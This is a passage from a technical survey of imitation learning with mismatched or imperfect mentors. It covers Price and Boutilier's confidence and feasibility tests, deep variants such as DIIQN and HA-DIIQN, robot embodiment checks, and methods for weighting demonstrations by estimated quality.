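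Another experiment used a trap to evaluate the confidence test. The goal was worth 1, but the middle of the grid contained four cells worth 5, enclosed by obstacles so that only a diagonal move could reach them. Neither agent could move diagonally, but the learner did not know this, and its prior counts treated all the surrounding cells as equally likely destinations. The mentor kept to a path around the outside, so the learner never saw evidence of what the mentor could do near the trap.

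An example shows why the learner needed the test. Suppose each prior count is 1, γ is 0.9, and the learner is diagonally next to one of the enclosed cells. The mentor's imagined move has a one-in-nine chance of reaching that cell, which makes the move worth 0.5, ignoring the other cells. A goal worth 1 is worth only 0.35 from ten moves away. After 20 failed attempts with each of its own actions, the learner values them at 0.16, but it still values the mentor's move at 0.5 because nothing has changed that estimate. With c = 5, the lower bounds are −0.59 for the learner's actions and −1.74 for the mentor's move, so the learner stops relying on the mentor there.

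The results fit this calculation. The learner with c = 0, which amounts to no test, got stuck every time, while the learner with c = 5 always escaped. Its values in the middle of the grid were high at first, then fell as it gained experience. It did slightly worse than the control, a small loss in a task designed to mislead it.

The largest gain came in a 25-by-25 maze with 286 obstacles, where the shortest route took 133 steps and dead ends were up to 22 steps long. The learner with a mentor found a reliable route after about 20,000 steps, while the control took about 200,000. (Price and Boutilier gave the control's figure as 150,000 when they described the maze in 1999.) The learner with a mentor soon reached the goal about six times per 1,000 steps, the best rate possible given the noise. When the control first had a reliable route, it reached the goal only about four times per 1,000 steps,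 partly because it was still making many random moves to explore. Reducing those moves sooner would have slowed its learning, so the time each agent took to find a reliable route is the fairer comparison.

In these tasks the mentor was heading for the same goal as the learner. In another maze, it was travelling between two other places and used a shortcut that would also help the learner. Cells along the shortcut sent any agent that stepped on them back to the start, so agents exploring at random usually found a longer, safer route first. The learner later found the shortcut by watching the mentor, and almost doubled the rate at which it reached its goal. A mentor travelling the other way would not have helped, because the learner did not know that moves could be reversed.

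The learner can also take different parts of a route from different mentors. In one task, neither of the two mentors travelled the whole way from the learner's start to its goal. The learner combined parts of both routes with its own exploration and learned much faster than the control.

For simplicity, Price and Boutilier did not use confidence when comparing mentors with each other. The learner picks the mentor with the highest estimated value, then compares that mentor with itself. They point out that this can leave good evidence unused. In the second case in the table, suppose another mentor has counts of 20 and 20. Its move is worth 0.45, and its lower bound of 0.309 is above the learner's 0.247, so it would pass the test. The learner never considers it, because the mentor with counts of 2 and 1 has a higher estimate. That mentor then fails the test, so the learner falls back on its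 own value of 0.36.

### Pooling the evidence

The confidence test uses only one source in each state, even if both are useful. It also doesn't identify which action produced the mentor's results. Price and Boutilier suggested in 1999 that a learner could also benefit from watching a mentor that ends up in a bad state, although they did not test this. To make full use of such a warning, the learner would have to work out which of its own actions leads to that state.

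Price and Boutilier's 2003 Bayesian model pools the two sources instead. An example with invented figures shows how Bayes' rule can do this. Suppose the learner has two actions, A and B, each leading to either a good state or a bad one. Its counts, including prior counts, are 3 good and 1 bad for A, and 1 good and 3 bad for B. It assigns equal probability to the mentor using A or B, then sees the mentor reach the good state in nine out of ten tries.

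This result is about 18 times as likely if the mentor is using A, so the probability that it is using A rises from 50 to 95 per cent. If it is, the learner should add the mentor's results to its own, giving A counts of 12 and 2. If not, A's counts stay at 3 and 1. Averaging over the two possibilities raises A's estimated chance of reaching the good state from 75 to 85 per cent. B's estimate rises from 25 to 27 per cent.

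The learner has now used both sources to work out which action to take. If the mentor had reached the bad state nine times out of ten, the same calculation would have shown that the learner should avoid B. Price and Boutilier add that their model works well with Bayesian exploration methods, which estimate the value of the information gained from trying an action.

The calculation still depends on the two agents having the same abilities. In the example, the learner divides all the probability between A and B, so it would credit one of them with the mentor's results even if the mentor were using an action the learner lacked.

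### Confidence in a deep network

Counting works only if the learner keeps returning to the same states, but in a video game it may never see exactly the same screen twice. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) adapts the idea to such tasks with the Deep Implicit Imitation Q-Network (DIIQN). It is based on the *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action. A DQN stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them. For each sample, it adjusts itself to reduce the *loss*, the squared difference between its estimate and a target. The target is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state.

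The DIIQN learner starts with a collection of the mentor's state changes but not its actions. After each of its own actions, the learner compares the resulting state change with each of the mentor's. If the match is the closest so far for one of them, the learner labels that mentor step with the action it just took and records the distance between the two changes as the error. It also looks for mentor states similar to its current one. If it finds any, it picks one at random and stores the mentor's step alongside its own.

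Each such sample provides two losses, L_a for the learner's step and L_e for the mentor's. DIIQN combines them using a weight Φ between 0 and 1:

L = Φ L_e + (1 − Φ) L_a

Φ = min(ΔQ × w, ε)

Here ε is a measure of reliability, not the exploration rate. The three parts of Φ are

ΔQ = σ(β[Q(s_e, a_e) − Q(s_e, a_a)])

w = log(1 + min(n, n_max)) / log(1 + n_max)

ε = 1 − error / (largest possible error)

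In the first formula, s_e is the mentor's state, a_e is the action inferred for the mentor and a_a is the learner's action. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply it does so. ΔQ is therefore above one half if the network assigns a higher value to the mentor's action than to the learner's. The weight w discounts ΔQ where the network has had little training. It depends on n, the number of times training has drawn on that part of the mentor's data, up to a ceiling n_max. The last term, ε, limits the mentor's influence if the learner has not found a close match for its step.

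Suppose β is 1 and the network's value for the mentor's action is 2 points higher than its value for the learner's. Then ΔQ is 0.88. With n_max at 150,000, as in the main game experiments, w is 0.58 after 1,000 updates, and the product of ΔQ and w is 0.51. If ε is 0.95, Φ is 0.51, and the two losses have about equal weight. If the inferred action is doubtful and ε is only 0.3, Φ falls to 0.3.

Only w and ε measure the amount or quality of the data. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe ΔQ as an assessment of the expert's quality, but it is the network's own estimate and may be wrong. The mentor's loss also helps train that network, so ΔQ is not an independent check on the mentor's competence.

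The DIIQN weight also changes over time in the opposite way to Price and Boutilier's test, under which the learner relies most on the mentor when it has little experience of its own. DIIQN gives the mentor little weight at first because an untrained network cannot yet evaluate the mentor's actions. In the game *Space Invaders*, the weight rose for the first 1.5 million training steps, stayed high for another million and then fell almost to zero over the last 2.5 million. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis acknowledge that the method underuses the mentor early in training, when Price and Boutilier expected a mentor to be most useful.

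They tested DIIQN on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. The mentors were DQN agents whose training they had stopped early, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Averaged over ten runs, DIIQN scored between 24 and 130 per cent higher than an ordinary DQN in four of the games after 5 million steps. It made no difference in *Freeway*, which a DQN can learn easily without help.

DIIQN also beat the mentors and three other methods that imitate from observation alone in the three games where Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis made that comparison. This result is weaker evidence for DIIQN's confidence mechanism, because the other methods try to match the mentor and do not learn from the game's score. The comparison with DQN is fairer because DIIQN and DQN both receive the score.

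More mentor data helped, but with diminishing gains. In *Space Invaders*, where the mentors scored 95, DIIQN scored 115 with 15,000 mentor steps, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. The learner also did better with a stricter threshold for treating mentor states as similar to its own. Its score rose from 126 to 186 when the required similarity was raised from 85 to 97 per cent. In this game, the player can be in different positions in two states that differ by only one pixel, so states that look similar may require different actions.

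Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also recommend a high n_max, because results varied more between runs when it was 100,000 than when it was 150,000 or 225,000. Their formula makes this hard to explain, because the logarithm rises so quickly at first that w reaches one half after about 390 updates out of 150,000, and raising n_max from 100,000 to 225,000 lowers w by at most 7 per cent. They did not report results without ΔQ, w or ε, so the experiments do not show which of them is responsible for the gains. In two mazes, results varied less than with an earlier version that switched completely between the two losses, but that version was also simpler in other ways.

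Another problem is that the mentor's loss, as printed, uses the reward from the learner's own step, because the mentor's data contains no rewards. If the learner fires and scores a point, while the mentor in a similar state moved left, the formula credits moving left with the point. This error can arise whenever the two steps earn different rewards, which is most likely when the agents act differently and the learner has something to learn from the mentor. Price and Boutilier avoid it by assuming that the learner knows the reward for every state. They explicitly did not assume that the two agents had the same goals, although Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that the 2003 paper did.

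A close match can also be misleading. In the MinAtar tests, the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the one the agent had chosen. If that happened to the learner, it could match a mentor's step exactly and label it with the wrong action. The recorded error would be zero, so ε would be 1, and the label would be permanent because no later match could be closer. Price and Boutilier's comparison is less vulnerable to a single accident because it uses the distribution of results over many attempts.

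DIIQN works only with a fixed set of separate actions, and its designer must choose a suitable measure of distance between states. Its error measure is also ambiguous, because a large error may mean either that the learner has not yet tried the right action or that it has no such action.

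## Testing whether the learner can do what the mentor did

A learner that has watched its mentor step east a hundred times knows where that step leads, but may be unable to take it. In the grid with mismatched moves, suppose the mentor is in cell A. Cell B is just east of A, and cell C is just north of B. The learner can't step east from A to B, but it can reach C by moving north-east. Let B be worth 1 and γ be 0.9. Ignoring noise, A is worth 0.9 to the mentor, which can step directly to B, and 0.81 to the learner, which has to go through C.

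The augmented backup treats the mentor's move as one of the learner's own, so it values A at 0.9. Nothing the learner does in A can lower this value, because its results change only the estimates for its own actions, and the backup keeps the higher of those estimates and the value of the mentor's move. The confidence test makes the error harder to remove. Each new observation of the mentor's move reduces the uncertainty about it, which raises the lower bound on its value towards 0.9, and none of the learner's actions can match that. The learner's only mistake is to assume that it can make the same move, since its confidence about where the mentor goes is justified. It therefore keeps returning to A for a value that it can never obtain.

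### The feasibility test

In Price and Boutilier's remedy, the learner compares the mentor's move in each state with every action it has there. If they all differ from the mentor's move, the learner drops that move and does an ordinary Bellman backup. Until it has enough data to tell, it assumes the move is feasible. If that assumption is wrong, the error tends to get corrected, because the learner is drawn to states it overvalues, and its visits supply the data the test needs.

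The learner makes the comparison separately for each state t that an action might lead to. It divides the difference between the two estimated probabilities by a measure of their uncertainty:

z = |Pr_o(s, a, t) − Pr_m(s, t)| / √v

v = (n_o σ_o² + n_m σ_m²) / (n_o + n_m)

Here n_o and n_m are the learner's and the mentor's counts for the move from s to t, including prior counts, and σ_o² and σ_m² are the variances of the two estimates. If z exceeds a threshold Z, the learner concludes that the action differs from the mentor's.

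The designer sets Z by choosing α, the acceptable chance of declaring two identical actions different. Price and Boutilier say to solve 2α = 1 − 1/Z², but this looks like a mistake. With α at 0.05 it gives a Z of only 1.05, and lowering α lowers Z, which would increase false alarms instead of reducing them. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/Z² of a distribution lies more than Z standard deviations from the mean. Setting that share equal to α gives Z = 1/√α, or about 4.5 at α = 0.05. This agrees with how they apply the inequality in the confidence test.

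The threshold has to be higher when an action has several possible outcomes, because each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* raises it by dividing α by the number of comparisons. This works because the chance of at least one false alarm is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. With nine cells within reach, Z becomes √(9/0.05), or 13.4. The learner rejects an action if any outcome is above the threshold, but it judges the mentor's move infeasible only if it rejects every action it has. The number of actions needs no correction, because if one of them does match the mentor's, the learner can reach the wrong verdict only by rejecting that particular action.

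The test also needs a minimum number of samples. Price and Boutilier require one because estimates from small counts are far from normally distributed. A stronger reason is that their formula can reject the right action before the learner has tried it. Suppose the mentor has left A 100 times and reached B on 95 of them, and every prior count is 1. If the learner has never tried going north-east, its z for reaching B is 24. Rejecting north-east would be correct, but an eastward move that was available to the learner but untried would also score 24. This happens because v averages the two variances and gives the mentor's much larger count most of the weight, so the learner's uncertainty about its own action has little effect on v. An eastward move would have to succeed four times before the test stopped rejecting it.

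The variance of a difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances. If v is that sum, z starts at 7.4 for both moves. For north-east, z crosses the threshold after nine tries that all end in C, while for a real eastward move it stays well below the threshold.

With enough data, the test will reject any action whose outcome probabilities differ even slightly from the mentor's. For example, a robot with a worn motor that goes east 90 per cent of the time would eventually be judged unable to match a mentor that does so 95 per cent of the time. Price and Boutilier mention that a smoother criterion could measure how closely the learner can duplicate a move, and later work does this with graded feasibility scores.

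### Searching for a bridge

Rejecting the mentor's move can do the learner more harm than the error it removes. If the learner already knows that north-east leads from A to C and that south leads from C to B, the value of A falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, and the learner still heads that way. Price and Boutilier call this *spontaneous bridging*, because the learner has found the bridge without looking for it. But if the learner has never gone south from C, it treats that move as equally likely to end in any of nine cells. C is then worth about 0.1 and A slightly less. The cells that lead to A lose their value too, and the learner stops exploring toward B, even though it could have reached B from A in two moves.

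*k-step repair* is meant to prevent this collapse. When the learner finds that the mentor's move from A is infeasible, it first searches its own model for a bridge, a sequence of at most k actions that is likely enough to reach a later point on the mentor's route. If it finds one, it marks A as bridged and drops the mentor's move. Otherwise, it keeps the inflated value for now so that it will return to A, where it explores at random each time. After n failed attempts, it marks A as irreparable and drops the mentor's move.

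Each attempt is a random walk of k² steps, which ends about k steps away on average, although the pseudocode in the 2003 paper stops the walk after k steps. In the example, the learner can get from A to B by going north-east and then south, or south and then north-east. A walk that picks among four moves at random begins with one of these pairs an eighth of the time. With n = 20, the value that Price and Boutilier used, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one walk begins this way, ignoring noise. One crossing may not be conclusive, though, because the learner would then estimate from its counts that going south from C reaches B only two times in ten.

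A learner with a small n may give up on a bridge that exists, while one with a large n wastes time on gaps it cannot cross. Price and Boutilier warn that a learner with a large n can do worse for a while than one with no mentor. For grids with little noise and eight neighbours per cell, they suggest an n above 8k − 4, based on the number of cells around the edge of the search area. For k = 3 that means more than 20, so their own setting was just short of it. Because the attempts always end, the search cannot stop the learner from eventually finding the best policy.

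They call random walks a naive strategy and suggest planning a bridge instead. They also note that a learner that has failed to bridge many gaps could infer that it is too unlike its mentor and stop trying. Their method doesn't include this inference, so the learner starts afresh in every state.

### Mismatched moves, walls and a river

Price and Boutilier first tried the test on the open ten-by-ten grid with mismatched moves. They compared an imitator that used the test, an imitator that did not, and a control with no mentor, averaging the results over ten runs. Without noise, the learners could reach the goal at most about 37 times per 1,000 steps, against 56 for the mentor. The imitator with the test reached its best rate first, followed by the control. The imitator without the test had some early successes but often got stuck, and it never settled at the best rate. It reached the goal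 only because noise sometimes moved it off course.

The ranking was the same in the grid where only the learners faced obstacles. In a harder version from 2003, obstacles covered all but two of the states on the mentor's route. The imitator with the test built a separate route alongside it. Its untested actions seemed to offer a chance of stepping onto the mentor's cells, so some of the value of those cells spread to neighboring cells, which the learner then followed. It was only marginally faster than the control. The imitator without the test got stuck at a doorway, where the mentor's route led into a wall.

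These learners often found bridges by chance before the test cut off the mentor's guidance, so a further experiment had to make such chance finds unlikely. The agents had to cross a river three steps wide, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step in it, to reach a goal with a reward of 1. The mentor walked along the bank and then east across the water. The learner had the skewed moves, so it could not follow this path.

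Both imitators lost reward at first because they followed the mentor's example into the river. The one without repair classified the crossing as infeasible and then avoided the water, so it never found the goal. The one with repair, using k = 3, kept exploring at random and losing reward until it found a bridge, then quickly settled on the best route. The control found the goal only once in ten runs.

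The best route cannot have been a step-by-step copy of the mentor's. Replacing each eastward step with north-east and then south would have meant six steps in the water and a total penalty of 1.2, more than the goal was worth. Going north-east three times in a row would have brought a penalty of 0.6. The bridge was useful because it let the value of the goal reach the near bank, and the learner's ordinary backups could then find a crossing with a smaller penalty.

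Price and Boutilier chose these problems to show that both techniques were necessary. The results establish that leaving out either one can make the learner fail, but they are little evidence of how often that would happen in tasks that weren't designed to show it.

### Fracture

The number of states in which the mentor misleads the learner is a poor guide to how much harm it does, because the arrangement of those states also matters. Price and Boutilier proposed a measure of this called *fracture*. A state is *disputed* if the best action there differs between the two agents. If D is the set of disputed states, fracture is the average distance from a disputed state to the nearest undisputed one:

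F = (1/|D|) × Σ_(s in D) min_(t not in D) M(s, t)

M(s, t) is the smallest number of moves the learner needs to get from s to t. If five disputed states are scattered among undisputed ones, the fracture is 1. If the same five form a corridor with undisputed states at both ends, their distances to the nearest undisputed state are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so the fracture, which is the average, is 1.8. A learner in the middle of the corridor needs three moves to reach a state where the mentor's example is useful.

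They tested the measure on four tasks in which the route to the goal split repeatedly into an upper and a lower path. Penalties taught the mentor to take the upper path, while the learner's best choice was the lower one. Longer loops gave a higher fracture. The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which the learner found its best policy. Each row is for one value of the initial exploration rate, δ_I, and dashes mark combinations with no reported result.

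| δ_I | Fracture 0.5 | Fracture 1.7 | Fracture 3.5 | Fracture 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 70 | – | – | – |
| 0.005 | 90 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.001 | – | 80 | – | – |
| 0.0005 | – | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.0001 | – | 90 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.00005 | – | – | – | 100 |
| 0.00001 | – | – | – | 100 |

Price and Boutilier conclude that higher fracture calls for more exploration. Success in the table rises as δ_I falls, which fits this conclusion if δ_I is a decay rate, setting how quickly exploration declines, but not if it is an exploration rate. On that reading, an imitator that reached 90 per cent success with a decay rate of 0.005 at the lowest fracture needed a rate between 50 and 100 times smaller at the highest.

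The lowest fracture in the table, 0.5, is also puzzling. By the formula, fracture cannot be below 1, since every disputed state is at least one move from an undisputed one. It could be that low if the average included the undisputed states as zeros.

The experiment varied where the two agents' interests conflicted but not what they were able to do, so it is only indirect evidence about missing actions. Fracture is also undefined if the agents have no actions in common, because every state is then disputed. Even when fracture is defined, a learner could not calculate it in advance without knowing its own best policy.

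### Error thresholds and replayed experience

The feasibility test needs counts for every state and action, which a deep network does not keep. DIIQN, the deep version of implicit imitation, instead records an error for each of the mentor's steps, which is the distance between that step and the learner's closest match. Chrysomallis and colleagues replaced the test with this error in Heterogeneous Actions DIIQN (HA-DIIQN), which they presented at AAAI in 2025. The learner treats a step as infeasible if its error is above a threshold the designer sets.

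The learner then looks for a bridge in its replay memory, the store of past experiences it trains on. Starting from stored states that resemble A, it follows what it did next for up to k steps and checks whether any state along the way resembles one of the next n states on the mentor's route. It can build a bridge from parts of different runs, such as one that went from A to C and another that passed through C on its way to B. It saves the first action of the shortest bridge found so far and the state that action led to, in case newer experiences overwrite the originals.

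During training, the saved step replaces the mentor's. In the example, the network learns the value of going north-east from A instead of the eastward step, using the value of C as part of the target. It doesn't train directly on the rest of the bridge, because it can learn the value of C through ordinary training. If the learner has found no bridge, it ignores the mentor's step.

Chrysomallis and colleagues consider it an advantage that their learner, HA-DIIQN, does not need to simulate steps. Price and Boutilier's learner simulated them with a model built from its own experience, so the real difference is that HA-DIIQN needs no such model. HA-DIIQN also lacks the deliberate search in which Price and Boutilier's learner returns to a gap and explores around it, so it can find a bridge only among things it has already done. At the river, it would first have to get across through ordinary exploration.

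HA-DIIQN also keeps a bridge without checking how often it works. In an extended version of the method, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis dropped the reliability term from the mentor's weight for bridged steps, because the learner is certain to have taken the action itself. But in a noisy task, that action may have led to C only once, by luck. The printed loss also shares DIIQN's flaw of using the reward from the learner's own latest step, even though the replay memory holds the actual reward for the bridge's first step.

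#### Results in two mazes

Chrysomallis and colleagues compared HA-DIIQN with DIIQN and with a plain DQN, which had no mentor. In a 30-by-30 maze, the mentor supplied one recording of its best route, and the only moves the learners shared with it were north and south. In Point Maze, a simulated ball with inertia had to roll to a target. The mentor pushed it along the two axes and the learners pushed it diagonally, so the only action they shared was doing nothing. The table gives the episode at which each learner converged, averaged over 30 runs.

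| Task | HA-DIIQN | DIIQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-by-30 maze | 1,140 | 3,760 | 3,900 |
| Point Maze | 110 | 250 | 260 |

DIIQN was barely faster than DQN, so the mentor's data was almost useless to a learner that assumed it could copy every step. But DIIQN did not get stuck, as the tabular imitator without a feasibility test did. DIIQN labels each of the mentor's steps with one of the learner's own actions, so it never treats the learner as having an action it lacks.

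Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis later reran both tasks with a revised method and suboptimal mentors. In the maze, HA-DIIQN reached the best performance after 43,000 steps, compared with 90,000 for DIIQN and 121,000 for DQN. In Point Maze, it reached a reward of 0.95 within 211,000 steps, while the other two reached 0.83 at about 300,000. Training stopped at 300,000 steps, so the slower learners might have caught up later.

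Both tasks are simple, and neither baseline was built for a mentor whose actions differ from the learner's. The experiments therefore show that bridging is better than ignoring the mismatch, but not how it compares with other ways of handling it. An appendix to the conference paper reports a smaller advantage in simulated driving, where the mentor had continuous controls and the learner had to choose from a fixed set of actions.

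#### What a large error means

Chrysomallis and colleagues acknowledge that a feasible step may have a large error because the learner has not yet tried the right action. They reply that such a step is of little use to the learner anyway, and that it stops counting as infeasible once the learner finds a close enough match. This is reasonable if the learner explores widely. Until it finds that match, though, the learner may train on a two-step bridge when it could have made the mentor's move in one step, and if its exploration declines too soon, it may never discover that it could.

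A small error can also mislead, because the result depends on the scale of the distance measure. In a 30-by-30 maze with both coordinates scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance between neighbouring cells is only 2.4 per cent of the largest possible distance. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list an infeasibility threshold of 0.95 for Point Maze. If that means two steps must be 95 per cent alike, then with the same setting in the grid maze, north-east would count as a match for east and the learner would never look for a bridge. The designer also has to choose k and n (4 and 3 in Point Maze) and a separate threshold for treating two states as similar. Searching the replay memory also takes more computation as the memory grows.

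### Robots with different bodies

A robot's designer usually knows the lengths of its limbs and the limits of its joints, so can rule out many movements before the robot tries them. The standard calculation is *inverse kinematics*, which finds joint angles that would put the robot's hand in a given position. The 2026 work on robot learning differs mainly in how it handles a demonstration that fails such a check.

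The simplest response to a demonstration that the learner cannot perform is to discard it. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) describes a system that learns from people using a handheld gripper, which records movements that the robot may be unable to make. Its developers solve the inverse kinematics for their robot, replay the movements in a simulator and discard unsuitable recordings. In one folding example, a single frame exceeds the robot's limits, so they discard the whole episode. They also discard any episode with a speed, acceleration or jerk above the 99th percentile of the data set, which removes unusual movements whether or not the robot could perform them. On the grid, discarding every episode that breaks the learner's limits would reject the mentor's entire route because of one eastward step.

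*DexEngine* (2026) comes closer to repair. Its method transfers the movements of human hands to robot hands, then searches for a position and orientation of the scene, relative to the robot, that lets the arms follow those movements. It then adjusts the timing so that no joint exceeds its speed limit. The robot can thus follow the same path by taking longer, like a learner that takes two moves to cover one of the mentor's.

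A check designed for one robot may also work for a similar one. *FeasibleCap* (2026) describes a system that warns people during a demonstration if a particular robot could not follow it. Eight of 10 replays succeeded when the check used a model of the robot that later replayed the movements, and 7 of 10 succeeded when it used a model of a different arm. Ten trials each are too few to distinguish these rates, and both arms had seven joints and similar reach, so the result provides little evidence about robots that differ more.

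Kallakuri (2026), in *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body*, covered a wider range of robots. His system checks whether a robot can move the object along the same path as the person did, regardless of how the person's hand moved, so it copies effects. He tested 42 recordings on eight robots in simulation, which gave 157 attempts or refusals. To pass, a robot had to keep the object within 50 millimetres and 15 degrees of its original path for at least 85 per cent of the scored frames, without collisions or unsuitable movements.

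The robots passed in 31.2 per cent of cases and failed in 52.2 per cent. In another 14 per cent, the system refused before the robot moved, for instance because the gripper could not open wide enough for the object. The remaining cases had incomplete records. The refusals seem justified, since 13 cases that the checks would have refused ran anyway, and all of them failed. Five of these involved one robot whose published model has a hand that cannot move. Most attempts failed in any case, but if the checks were uninformative and the cases independent, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that the other eight would all fail.

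However, the checks caught only a minority of the problems, with 22 refusals against 82 failures. Kallakuri found that a robot's description predicted its results barely better than guessing. Whether a robot could follow a path also depended on how it picked up the object. When the system chose the grip that would let the robot complete most of the path, 33 per cent of cases passed, compared with 13 per cent when it chose the best grip on its own. Testing one step at a time would miss this, because a feasible grip can make a later movement impossible. The simulation ignored forces, and Kallakuri had not yet trained a robot on the results. He also founded the company that developed the system.

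When descriptions predict so little, a robot can judge feasibility from its own experience, as the learner on the grid does. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method in which one network learns to distinguish the robot's state changes from the mentor's, and the robot earns reward when the network misclassifies its state changes as the mentor's. The paper adds another network, trained to reconstruct state changes the robot has experienced. If this network reconstructs one of the mentor's state changes badly, the robot has probably never done anything like it, and the method gives that part of the demonstration a low weight.

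This reverses Price and Boutilier's default, since the robot in effect treats a movement as infeasible until it has done something similar. In a test with a simulated point that had a speed limit, the average weight of feasible demonstrations was 0.14 after 100 rounds of training and 0.92 after 3,000. The weight of infeasible ones also rose, from 0.02 to 0.14. Part of the increase may be due to the method's thresholds, which loosen during training. The cautious default keeps impossible movements from distorting early learning, but it also gives the robot little reason to attempt a feasible movement far from anything it has done. An optimistic learner would try it.

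Takebayashi and colleagues then recorded people reaching for an object and picking it up, deliberately including fast and steeply tilted movements that a four-legged robot would find difficult. They trained the robot in simulation and tested it on real hardware, with ten trials in each of four settings. The robot succeeded in 70 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 10 to 20 per cent when trained by the same method without feasibility weights. When the method weighted demonstrations by estimated quality instead of feasibility, the robot succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent.

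Their estimate accounts for what the robot's body can do but not for its surroundings. It gives a movement feasible on an open floor the same weight when an obstacle is in the way. Price and Boutilier's test can detect the obstacle because it checks each state separately, but it therefore needs new samples in every state.

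## Weighting mentors of uneven or unknown competence

A mentor's movement may be a mistake even if the learner can reproduce it. The risk is greatest when the demonstrations come from several people, or from one person who is good at only part of the task. Price and Boutilier's learner could compare mentors because it knew the reward for every state. Most imitation learners do not know the rewards, so they need another way to decide how much weight to give each demonstration.

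The usual approach gives each demonstrated step x, meaning a state and the action the mentor took there, a weight w(x). The learner then minimises

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) ℓ(x_i, θ)

where θ stands for the learner's adjustable parameters, n is the number of steps and ℓ is an ordinary imitation loss. In behavioural cloning, ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the mentor's action. Suppose two poor mentors always go east from a cell and a good one always goes south. With equal weights, the cloned policy goes east two times in three. If each eastward step has a weight of 0.2 and each southward step a weight of 1, the policy goes south 71 per cent of the time. The methods differ mainly in where they get the weights.

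### Scores from human judges

People who cannot perform a task well can often tell how well someone else is doing it. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of basketball fans and proposes having such people score some of the demonstrated steps. The score r(x) is the probability that step x came from an optimal mentor. The paper calls this a confidence score, although it measures competence.

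Their methods build on *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL). In GAIL, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that a step came from the learner and not from a mentor, and the learner tries to fool it. Wu and colleagues weight the mentors' side of this contest:

min_θ max_D { E_learner[log D(x)] + E_mentors[(r(x)/α) log(1 − D(x))] }

Here α is the average score, so the weights average 1. If a third of the steps are optimal, a step with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 2.7 and one with a score of 0.1 has a weight of 0.3.

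Scoring every step would be expensive, so both methods use scores for only some of the steps. 2IWIL trains a classifier on the scored steps and uses it to estimate the missing scores. IC-GAIL instead mixes the learner's steps with poor demonstrated steps and trains the learner until the mixture looks like the whole data set. If the mixture has the same proportion of poor steps as the data set, the learner's steps must then look like the optimal mentor's.

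The tests of both methods used five simulated robots, with equal numbers of steps from an optimal policy and two partly trained ones. A fifth of the steps had scores, for example 500 out of 2,500 for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. Both methods did far better than GAIL without scores, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four of the five tasks. A learner that used only the scored steps did worse, so the unscored steps were useful.

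The theory does not fully explain IC-GAIL's success. When the learner's share of the mixture is small, its steps have little influence on the discriminator's training and it learns slowly, so Wu and colleagues set that share to 70 per cent, although only about a third of the demonstrations were optimal. With those proportions, matching the mixture to the data would make the learner behave like the optimal mentor in only 48 per cent of its steps.

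The experiments also used a classifier trained on the demonstrations, rather than human judges, to supply the scores. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm, but people's errors may be systematic. Suppose all three mentors reach some state equally often and take the same, obviously right action there. The correct score is one third, because the action is equally likely to have come from any of the three. A person would probably score it close to 1, which would almost triple its weight and make the learner concentrate on easy decisions.

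### Weights learned from a ranking

A judge may find it easier to say which of two attempts was better than to give every step a probability. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, learn the weights from a few such comparisons. Their method, CAIL, has an *inner loss*, which is the weighted imitation loss, and an *outer loss*, which measures how well the result agrees with the ranking. Each round of training has three steps:

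θ′ = θ − μ ∇_θ L_in(θ, w)

w_new = w − ν ∇_w L_out(θ′)

θ_new = θ − μ ∇_θ L_in(θ, w_new)

The learner makes a trial update, works out how changing each weight would have affected the outer loss, adjusts the weights, and then makes the real update. The step sizes are μ and ν. By the chain rule, the weight of step i changes by (νμ/n) ∇L_out(θ′) · ∇ℓ_i(θ). A demonstrated step therefore gains weight if training on it also improves agreement with the ranking.

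To calculate the outer loss, CAIL uses AIRL, a form of adversarial imitation that infers a reward function while it imitates. If the inferred rewards put two ranked attempts in the wrong order, the loss is the difference between their total rewards. If the order is right, the loss is zero, apart from a tiny smoothing term.

Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on a simulated two-link arm that had to reach a target. They used 200 demonstrations, drawn equally from five policies that ranged from worse than random to optimal, and ranked ten of the demonstrations. CAIL's average return was −7.8, compared with −25.9 for AIRL without weights and −4.3 for the best policy. 2IWIL scored −23.1, but the comparison favours CAIL because 2IWIL had to use evenly spaced scores made up from the ranking. On a simulated four-legged robot, CAIL's lead over 2IWIL was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but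 it became significant when they removed all the optimal demonstrations. This suggests that CAIL can make good use of mediocre mentors.

CAIL did almost as well on the arm task with two ranked attempts (−8.0) as with all 200 ranked (−7.8). One comparison may have been enough because the poor policies were obviously bad, and some just spun the arm around without reaching the target. When mentors differ more subtly, a learner could get a single comparison right for the wrong reason, for instance because the better attempt happened to start nearer the target. Zhang and colleagues prove that training does not increase the outer loss if the imitation and ranking gradients point in similar directions, but this does not establish that a reward function that fits the ranking is the right one.

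### Expertise inferred from disagreement

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do without scores or rankings. Their method, ILEED, only needs to know who made each demonstration. It assumes that each demonstrator i follows a good policy π some of the time and otherwise acts at random:

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) π(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s))/|A|

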